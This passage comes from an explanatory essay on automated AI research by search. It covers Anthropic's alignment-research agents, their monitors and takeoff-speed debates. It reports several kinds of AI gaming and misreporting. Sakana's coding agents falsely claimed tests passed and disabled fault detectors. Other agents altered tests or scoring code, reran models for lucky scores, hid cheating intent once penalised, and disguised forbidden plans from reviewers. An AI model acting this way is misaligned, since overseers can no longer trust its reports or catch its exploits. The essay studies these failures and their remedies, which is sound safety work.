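where b is the original model's result and s the trained model's. A method that raises a result from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards progress on every benchmark. If there were two benchmarks and a method closed 50% of one gap and 8% of the other, its score would be √(0.5 × 0.08) = 20%. If it made no progress on one of them, its score would be zero.

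Before training, the agent had to write a *mini-paper*. This described the method, the reasons for trying it, the data and the training settings, and cited at least five related publications, but included no results. The system then froze the text and later published it alongside the score. One AI monitor read the code to check that it followed the rules. Another compared the code with the mini-paper, and rejected the method if the two differed in substance or if the paper left out details needed to repeat the experiment. Any later edit to the code required a new approval.

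Freezing the paper ensures that the stated reason came before the result, which prevents the practice Stein and Lipton described, in which a researcher finds something by luck and supplies the reasons afterwards. The second monitor makes it likely that the description matches the code. Neither safeguard shows that the stated reason is correct. An agent can correctly predict that a method will work and still be wrong about why, as the inventors of batch normalization probably were.

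### The comparison with human researchers

For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods probably had side effects. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but its tests were too small to catch moderate damage. The winning methods lowered the score on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

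Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas closed 20%.

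The comparison favored the agents, which made about 150 attempts at each failure and counted only the best, while the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. If 150 equally good methods received slightly noisy scores, the highest score would exceed the true value by more than two and a half standard deviations of the noise. Researchers at leading laboratories might also have done better with more time and resources. Chen, Wen and Kirchner treat the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

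They then gave 30 new runs a human idea as a starting point, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In the April study on learning from a weaker teacher, however, agents made much more progress when people assigned them different directions. The August agents may have needed less help because they worked on well-studied problems and started from a survey of the literature. The survey gave even the agents that chose their own direction access to human ideas. In a single test on sycophancy, removing it cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

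In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data, so a person could read all of it. But the scores covered only these ten failures, and Anthropic's training has to address many more.

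### More than anyone can read

Chen, Wen and Kirchner introduced mini-papers because the agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. But reading about all 1,601 proposed methods, at an hour each, would still take one person 40 working weeks, while the agents needed at most two days per failure.

A person could instead read only the ten winning papers in about ten hours, but would learn little about the attempts that led to them. Reading a random sample of the mini-papers would help estimate how common mistakes are. If 2% of them had a serious flaw, a sample of 100 would contain at least one flawed paper about 87% of the time. Reading that sample would take two and a half weeks and would still leave about 30 flawed mini-papers unidentified.

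Anthropic leaves it to AI monitors to read all of the agents' work. The monitor that checked the agents' code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may miss the same mistakes.

A laboratory could also require one of its researchers to explain each method before using it to train an important model, but it could then adopt new methods only as fast as its staff could learn them.

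### Predicting what comes next

The August agents' methods were broadly easy to predict. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents improved on the published versions. On sycophancy, for instance, they adjusted the model's internal activity while it wrote, which produced cleaner training examples. A reader who knows the literature can follow such variations fairly easily.

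This predictability depends on how people set up the search. In two extra runs, an AI judge rejected every method it did not consider new enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the human ideas' ratings of 36 and 41. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior, the new method for power seeking did much better than the earlier one, while the new method for sycophancy did worse.

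The methods also became more complex during each run, according to Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of the mini-papers. Later methods were both more complex and more successful, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and success weakened or reversed. Much of the added complexity may therefore have been unnecessary. In the April study, complexity rose at first and then levelled off while scores kept improving. Wen and colleagues explain that their agents usually tested which parts of a method mattered and had already removed most of the others. The two studies are hard to compare because the April ratings covered the agents' code, while the August ratings covered their write-ups. Evolutionary searches also accumulate unnecessary code. By the end of the searches for optimizers, about 70% of a program's statements had no effect on its output.

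Predicting where a discovered method will work is harder. In about half of 50 searches for optimizers, programs began to do worse on larger tasks early in the search, even as their scores on the small test tasks kept rising. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks ten times as large, and the survivors on tasks 100 times as large. The models they ultimately wanted to train could require more than 10,000 times the computation of a test task. Lion did well on many of these models, but on some large language datasets its advantage over AdamW was too small to distinguish from chance.

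Lion's short formula allows some predictions. Because every weight moves by a full step, the total change is usually larger than with AdamW, so Chen, Liang and colleagues could infer that Lion needs a smaller learning rate. DiscoRL allows fewer predictions, because nobody knows how to tell from its teacher's weights which tasks it will suit. Gaspard used the released teacher to train small agents on six tasks. They beat DQN on two, including the Atari game Qbert, where they averaged 874 points to DQN's 409, and lost on the other four, including Breakout, where they averaged 1.6 to DQN's 9.2. These agents were smaller and had far less experience than those in the original work, so the losses do not contradict its results.

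### Alien science

Wen and colleagues use the term *alien science* for ideas that people would not have considered. Their example is a method from the April study that selects which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. Using the strong model's internal representations of the examples, it favors those whose label fits their representation, whose close neighbors have the same label, and which lie in a crowded region. It also favors examples about which the weak teacher is moderately unsure. It then trains the strong model on the best-scoring half. The combination is unusual, but people can follow each calculation.

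Wen and colleagues can still understand their agents' ideas, and checking an idea takes them far less time than coming up with it would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. Research would then be, in their words, "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest *legibility training*, which would teach agents to produce work that people can understand, but do not describe how to do it.

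Such training would need a way to score legibility, and its benefits would depend on the score. If readers rated how clear an explanation was, agents would learn to write clear explanations, whether or not they were true. The original account of batch normalization was clear, and much of the field accepted it for about three years. In a stricter test, a reader would see the explanation and then predict the result of changing part of the method. An explanation that improved such predictions would have to capture something true about the method. But each prediction would require a new experiment and a person's time. A language model could replace the reader, but it might understand explanations that people cannot.

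Legibility training could also make agents avoid the unfamiliar ideas that people are least likely to find. The work on Lion suggests instead letting the search produce cluttered results and simplifying the best one afterwards. That works only if the best result contains a simple rule, and DiscoRL's network may not contain one.

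## What happens when the search exploits its own scoring?

A search keeps the candidates that score highest, whether or not they do what the researchers wanted. Some get high scores by luck. Others exploit a gap between the score and the goal, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. Reward hacking is the most evolution-like trait of automated research, because natural selection also preserves whatever works, regardless of how it works. A hoverfly has no sting, but its wasp-like stripes deter predators, so selection has preserved them. Even when a language model proposes changes for good reasons, the step that selects among them may use only the score.

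### Luck

The winning methods in Anthropic's August study probably owed part of their scores to luck, since, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, each was the best of about 150 noisy results. How large a part depends on how much the methods really differ. If true quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the real share of the winner's lead over the average method is

q² / (q² + e²),

where q is the standard deviation of true quality and e that of the noise. If the two are equal, half of the lead is luck. Averaging four tests of each method halves e and cuts the share due to luck to 20%.

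In the mathematics-competition experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, the accuracy of the designs the searches picked fell by more than 10% on the next year's questions, while the accuracy of a majority vote fell by only about 5%. The new questions were probably harder, which would explain the vote's decline. Much of the searches' additional decline was probably due to luck in the original scores. Reducing the noise in the scores to half a percentage point would take more than 60 answers to each question, at over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues therefore recommend testing every design briefly and retesting only the most promising, which is how they found their best one. Retesting the top fifth costs about half as much as testing every design thoroughly.

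Agents can also try to raise their scores through luck. In the August study, monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of these involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

### From EURISKO to digital organisms

Programs have exploited their own scoring for nearly as long as automated discovery has existed. Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and rated each one by the discoveries it had contributed to. One rule soon reached nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. The rules could alter EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually made a small part of the program impossible for them to modify.

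*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects similar stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, an evolutionary search had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the evaluator checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs that occurred only in the test environment.

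A longer search has more chances to find a loophole in its scoring. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits the evaluator, a search that tests 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of finding one, and a search that tests 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. Cumulative selection then builds on that candidate. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports this pattern in thousands of runs by AI agents. The visible score rose without any gain on the real tasks in 26.4% of cases at 10 steps of optimisation and in 57.8% at 100 steps.

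More selection can even make the true result worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 2022 experiment, by Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI, that used one model as the true judge of written answers and trained a second model to imitate it. As they selected harder for the imitation's score, the true judge's score rose, peaked and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed the curve

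d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

and α and β depend on how good the imitation is. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the ideal is to pick the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more than that gives a worse answer with a higher score.

### Cases in AI research

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's chips. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. Outsiders failed to confirm the speedups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The search had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it skip the correctness check in a number of cases. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared this to marking one's own homework. Sakana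 AI apologised, made its evaluation more robust and began revising its paper, according to a copy of its statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some of the company's self-rewriting coding agents claimed to have tested their code when they had not, and wrote false records showing that the tests had passed. Misled by their own records, these agents then treated their changes as tested. Sakana AI created a score for this fault and asked the system to improve that score. Many of the rewrites helped, but some disabled the code that detected the fault, despite explicit instructions not to, and one of these achieved a perfect score.

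AIDE², the system that rewrites research agents, gave a more encouraging result. Srikanth and colleagues had its agents speed up kernels, a task that was not used in selection, and then tested the kernels in programs that train real models. They counted a speedup as false if less than half of it remained in those programs or if the kernel crashed. The original agent produced false speedups in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and Weco's human-engineered agent in 39%. The gap between the last two is three cases, which could easily be chance. The measure also counts accidental overfitting to the test, so it doesn't show how often an agent deliberately cheated.

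The final AIDE² agent also contained a patch to the evaluation, which stopped one task's scoring program from abandoning every test case when a single one failed. The repair was legitimate, but an agent that can change its own evaluation can probably also corrupt it.

The clearest example of selection favoring a fake is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), another study by Weco's researchers. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together.

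| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, which the search dropped | 53% | 43% |
| Stored answers posing as a compiler, which the search kept | 97% | 0% |
| Database whose features worked only separately | 100% | 35% |

The first two programs came from the same run. Deliberate fakes were rare, and failures like the database's were much more common. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, presumably because they could more often build a program that actually worked.

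### Blind and knowing exploitation

Ofria's organisms had no concept of a test. Random mutations produced their response to the test inputs, and selection preserved it. Searches that use language models can exploit an evaluator just as blindly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a change that raised an agent's score, though it broke no rule and had no meaningful content. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) warns that a kernel can pass a correctness check by accident when values left over from another calculation fill in answers the kernel never computed.

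Other agents can say what they are doing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models raised their scores by altering tests or scoring code, or by obtaining the answers used to check their work. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, cites a benchmark in which the model gave an explicit rationale in its written reasoning in 72% of such episodes. It also reports that exploits now involve more steps than before.

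An agent that understands its evaluator is not searching blindly, even though it is pursuing the wrong goal. It can find exploits that random edits would almost never reach. If an exploit needs five coordinated changes and doesn't raise the score until all five are in place, cumulative selection has no partial success to keep, but an agent can plan all five.

Knowing exploitation is often easier to detect, at least for now, because the agent leaves a written account. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that hidden tests added little. But hidden tests were essential in SpecBench. The two results would be consistent if a judge can recognise an obvious trick, such as an edited test file, but finds nothing suspicious in a database whose parts merely fail to work together.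 Blind exploitation usually resembles the database case. It leaves no stated intention, so the way to detect it is to measure the result independently.

This advantage of written reasoning is fragile. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for stating its intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without saying so. Blind search can also produce evasion if the detector decides which candidates survive. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the real ones, the organisms evolved to use their faster copying only some of the time, so some escaped detection. That took many generations of failed attempts, whereas an agent can plan its evasion before anyone has caught it. A few of the agents in Anthropic's August study tried to disguise forbidden plans from the reviewer.

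### How well the remedies worked

Repeated evaluation helps filter out programs that scored well by luck, but not programs that found a loophole in the scoring, since those will probably score just as well the next time.

Selecting by a hidden score works better than selecting by a visible one. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² rejected after testing them on its private data had beaten the best agent so far on the visible score, so selection by that score could have accepted them. But once the hidden score decides which rewrites are kept, the search is optimizing for it too. Researchers still need further tests that play no part in selection, like those Srikanth and colleagues used.

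Showing agents more of the tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to nine on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task, because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands. More search did not reliably close the gap either.

In Anthropic's August study, code review before scoring seems to have stopped the more elaborate cheating. No method that copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer reached the top three for its type of bad behavior. One lucky repeat run did reach the top three, unsurprisingly, because its code contained nothing wrong. But the monitors may have missed other cases, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

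Asking agents to criticise their own work is less dependable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism reduced false gains on kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, had no consistent effect on algorithm problems, and made matters worse in some settings. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* likewise treats written instructions as guidance and relies on code inspection and isolation to block cheating.

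Researchers could also detect cheating by planting faulty test cases that no honest agent could pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an accidental example. Some agents had read the expected answers, which earlier runs had left accessible, and passing a faulty test case revealed that they had cheated. An agent that recognised a planted case could still avoid detection by deliberately failing it.

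### Goals without an automatic measure

All these remedies assume that someone can measure the real goal, at least occasionally. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare kind of bad behavior may have no benchmark, which leaves automated researchers with no score to improve. Other faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each measurement is slow. They worry that AI safety research will therefore advance more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

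Researchers can ask a language model to judge qualities that no program can measure, but the search can then exploit the judge. Tuning the judge to agree with people helps less than it appears to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* found that good agreement on a small set of examples substantially overstated how well the judge agreed with people in general.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping a set of experts' ratings as an independent check on the score. But those ratings go out of date because selection changes what the search produces. A judge can still agree with the experts about older results while overrating a new kind of result that the search has since begun to produce. Experts therefore have to keep rating new results for as long as the search runs.

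## Would research by search make takeoff faster or less continuous?

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test under which takeoff is continuous if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in one year would be far faster than any growth in history, but the slower doubling beforehand would give people some warning. Automated search could make takeoff faster by testing more ideas, and could make it less continuous if successes arrived less evenly.

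### Ideas as random draws

Some economists model research as a blind search. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, assumed that researchers draw new production techniques at random from a probability distribution. In this model, breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances, which would explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of researchers grew sixfold.

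After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution, as Jones (2022) shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. The distribution determines how far the record rises:

| How the quality of ideas varies | Average best of 10,000 | Average best of 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean | 3.85 | 4.38 | 14% |
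| Exponential distribution, in multiples of the average | 9.8 | 12.1 | 24% |
| Power law with exponent 2, in multiples of the lowest value | 177 | 560 | 216% |

Under this power law, one idea in x² is more than x times as good as the worst. Running ten times as many trials therefore roughly triples the best result. With a normal distribution, it adds only about half a standard deviation to the best result. Even if each standard deviation doubled the efficiency of AI training, that would be a gain of 44%.

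If the number of trials grows by a fixed percentage each year, the best idea also improves by a fixed percentage under a power law. Under the other two distributions, the annual percentage gain shrinks towards zero. Jones found another route to steady growth by building on economist Martin Weitzman's proposal that new ideas are combinations of old ones. N ingredients allow 2^N recipes, so ten more ingredients multiply the number of recipes by 1,024. If N grows exponentially, the best idea improves exponentially too, even under a normal distribution.

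But somebody has to evaluate the recipes, and Weitzman thought that this limits growth more than the supply of combinations does. Most combinations are bad, like chicken ice cream, an example attributed to the economist George Akerlof. Automation raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A training program with 30 optional changes has about a billion combinations, and a million GPUs could test each of them for five minutes in about four days. With ten more options, testing every combination would take about ten years.

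For the economy as a whole, Jones's evidence favors thin tails, meaning distributions like the normal in which extreme values are very rare. With thin tails, each new record is a small improvement, so the number of valuable ideas per year has to keep rising to sustain growth. A constant number would be enough under a power law, because each new record would be a large improvement. The annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have in fact risen substantially.

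The evidence from AI research is mixed. Searches within a fixed design look thin-tailed. Karpathy's agent found only small improvements, and random architectures from the DARTS space were almost equally accurate. The history of language models looks different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with one invention changed at a time and measured how much computation each saved. Most saved less than half. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together achieved a 7.9-fold saving, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

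Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the much larger training runs of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over LSTMs, the networks that came before transformers. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the correction of Kaplan's 2020 advice on model size contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This suggests a heavy tail, although the sample contains only inventions that succeeded, and the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights.

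Perhaps both patterns are real, with thin tails for adjustments to a design and heavier ones for new designs. In that case automated tuning would bring diminishing returns, and a large acceleration would depend on agents inventing new methods, which they did poorly in InnovationEval.

The economists' models leave out much of what makes automated search effective. They assume independent draws, whereas cumulative selection can add a gain in every round while improvements remain. Agents can also choose their trials better. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a system that decides how to divide its effort among lines of research. On a set of AI research tasks, it averaged 0.774 with about half as many attempts as a system called AutoResearch, which averaged 0.702. On one task it reached 0.889 in 14 attempts, while AutoResearch reached 0.727 in 30. Each system ran only once per task, so luck may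 explain part of the difference.

### Waiting and small-scale tests

A thousand week-long experiments take one week if a company can run them all at once, and 19 years if each depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an article in which the economist Phil Trammell calls the technology for working in parallel a missing parameter in models of an intelligence explosion.

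Small experiments are quicker, but their results may not hold in large models. Some inventions are *scale-dependent*, meaning they save a larger share of computation in larger training runs. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the scale of training in 2017, the estimated ratio was about 77.

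A search that tested only small models would still have chosen the transformer, though it would have underestimated its benefit. It would probably have missed the correction to Kaplan's advice, because the old and new advice work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan tested. Josephson's guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. Small tests can also overestimate a benefit, as when the method from Anthropic's automated researchers brought no clear gain in a production model.

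### The dispute over computing power

AI companies cannot build chips and data centres nearly as fast as they can start new copies of an AI researcher. Forecasters therefore ask whether research on software alone could keep accelerating itself, a scenario they call a *software intelligence explosion*. In many models the answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

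If the number of chips is fixed and doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research that AI can do, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. At r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before, which leads to an explosion, while at r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that an explosion was plausible because estimates of r were around 1 or higher, and they doubted that a shortage of computing power would rule it out.

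The same year, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined how far research labor can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Three simple formulas show why this matters. In each, L is research labor and C is computing power for research. Both start at 1, then automation multiplies L by 100 while C stays the same.

| How labor and computing power combine | Formula for the rate of progress | Rate after automation |
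|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | (L + C)/2 | 50.5 |
| Each partly makes up for the other | L^0.55 × C^0.45 | 12.6 |
| Each is of little use without the other | 2/(1/L + 1/C) | 1.98 |

With the last formula, no amount of extra labor can bring the rate above 2. Whitfill and Wu analysed their data in two ways and got opposite answers. Labor easily replaced computing power in one analysis, but the two were complements, as in the last row, in the analysis that allowed for the growing size of experiments on frontier models. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether important ideas need large experiments.

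Work from 2026 has narrowed the question but not settled it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that past estimates of r are too high, because companies were enlarging their training runs while they measured progress. Suppose a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new methods then look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the company's 2025 budget of 10^25 operations, the old methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the new ones, a gain of 2.5 times.

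Davidson considers the correction small if companies compare methods every few months, as they probably do. It could still bring r below 1 if r is only slightly above it. In this example, the correction cuts the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, enough to lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. These numbers are invented, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish real ones.

### Kaplan's account

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, supplied some of the missing information in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed how Anthropic's pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before later training stages, had fallen over time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models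 released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. (The outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for Claude Mythos 5 may therefore be far too high, though Kaplan did not say which models were below the line.)

Kaplan thinks a company could perhaps stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

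This does not mean that research could accelerate with a fixed number of chips. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it. Anthropic has never had to work with a fixed supply, either. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

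It is also unclear how much of the recent acceleration comes from AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the acceleration comes from that extra power. Tadepalli uses the middle formula from the table, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By this formula, if AI multiplied labor by four, progress would be 2.1 times as fast, and it would be four times as fast only if computing power also quadrupled.

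### The precedent of human evolution

The best-known argument for a discontinuous takeoff comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only people have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that successive improvements to brains did not bring steadily smaller returns, so modest changes to an AI system could also produce a huge leap in ability.

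Yudkowsky's argument is about what a better design can do, so making research more like natural selection by turning it into a search would hardly strengthen it. An engineer who worked out the same design from theory would get the same leap. Search makes a difference only if it finds such designs sooner, or finds them without anyone recognising what they can do.

Christiano replies that natural selection did not consistently select for the abilities that made humans successful. If it had, human ancestors would have improved at them gradually, and humans' rise would look continuous even over long periods. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so they should not see a similarly abrupt change.

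Automation strengthens this reply when the evaluator measures useful ability, because the search then selects for that ability in every round, but weakens the reply when the evaluator measures a poor proxy. For example, a search might select research agents for solving short programming puzzles but not for running long projects. If researchers later switch to a test of long projects, the agents may improve at these very quickly, because selection has only just begun to favor that ability and easy gains remain. That would resemble the change in selection pressure that Christiano sees in human evolution.

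The AI researcher Quintin Pope proposes a different cause in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (A sharp left turn is a sudden, broad leap in AI's capabilities.) Almost everything an animal learns dies with it, but culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates that a human brain makes two learning updates per second, or 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the genome. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning were passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

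Pope argues that AI developers have no such hidden reserve, because they spend most of their computation on training large models.

Of the three arguments, Pope's depends most on how companies do their research. A company that trained millions of models from scratch, kept the best designs and deleted everything the models had learned would waste learning, as evolution did. If it later found a way to pass that learning on, progress could jump. The early architecture searches worked somewhat like this, on a much smaller scale. Today's research agents instead begin with a great deal of human knowledge and leave code, notes and logs for their successors. Training new agents on those logs might speed up research considerably, but it would add to what agents already pass on.

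But Pope's premise about spending has become less secure. Pope doubted that all of OpenAI's tuning experiments for GPT-4 combined used as much computation as its final training run. According to Kaplan, companies now need large amounts of computation outside any single run. Pope also allows for another kind of fast takeoff, in which AI contributes to AI research and progress speeds up sharply around the time its contributions exceed people's. Pope expects this to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

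### Many small gains or a few large ones

More trials could make progress smoother. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of many independent gains that typically vary by about as much as their average size. With 100 gains, the annual total would vary by about 10%, and with 10,000 gains by about 1%. A company that automated its experiments and found a hundred times as many small improvements would then advance faster and more steadily.

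This averaging fails if one discovery outweighs the rest. The transformer, for example, accounted for 72% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. But most of its benefit arrived over several years, as companies built larger models.

The next discovery of this kind might arrive less gradually. Davidson imagines a method that saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A company that discovered it while all its models were small would get the benefit in stages, but one that already had enough chips for the large run would get the whole fourfold gain with its next model. That company would also have little warning if small tests had not shown the method's value.

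Progress could also jump when researchers open a new search space or build a new evaluator. On one mathematical problem, Gideoni and colleagues gained far more by enlarging the search space than earlier searches had gained within the old one. The closest recent example in AI research may be the reasoning models of 2024, which companies trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can often check.

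The blogger nostalgebraist examined this period in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's change to coding agents, but nostalgebraist suggests that the company may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In both cases the rate of progress changed abruptly, but ability did not jump. This is only one new training method, but it suggests that a new evaluator can make progress much faster without suddenly advancing AI by years.

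Smooth progress inside a company can look like a jump to outsiders. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models by November 2026, which scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index in August, September and November. Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4. If a company used its strongest models for research but released only a few of them, the public would see fewer and larger steps than the company's staff did.

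### Keeping up with faster research

People could lose track of AI research even if progress were continuous. Suppose a laboratory adopts ten new methods a month and its staff have time to study 20. If adoption doubles every three months, the laboratory will adopt 160 a month after a year, and its staff will have time to study only one in eight. Faster research would also leave less time to discover that an accepted explanation is wrong, as researchers eventually did for batch normalization.

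People can forecast progress without understanding every method, because an overall trend can stay regular even when individual discoveries are unpredictable. But this works only if the measurements keep their meaning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes how two common measures, pretraining loss and capability scores, have stopped moving together. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. Researchers disagree about why the two measures have diverged.

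The size of a training run has also become a poorer guide. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that research ability is getting harder to measure directly.

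Oversight falls behind if research speeds up but checks still take the same amount of time. If an outside review takes two months and research becomes four times as fast, the field will make as much progress during the review as it used to make in eight months. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access similar to employees'. This would let them test models before release, including those that do AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed waiting before using each new frontier model to advance AI capabilities. Waiting helps only if evaluators can learn something important in that time and the company is willing to act on it.

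Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how a company divides its computing power. These figures could reveal an acceleration before a more capable model is released. But if a measure becomes a limit, companies may game it as they might any other score. Kaplan warns that companies could make pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, or compensate for a limit with more reinforcement learning on smaller models. The extra reinforcement learning could increase the danger, because a flaw in one environment can encourage reward hacking, and Anthropic alone runs thousands of environments.

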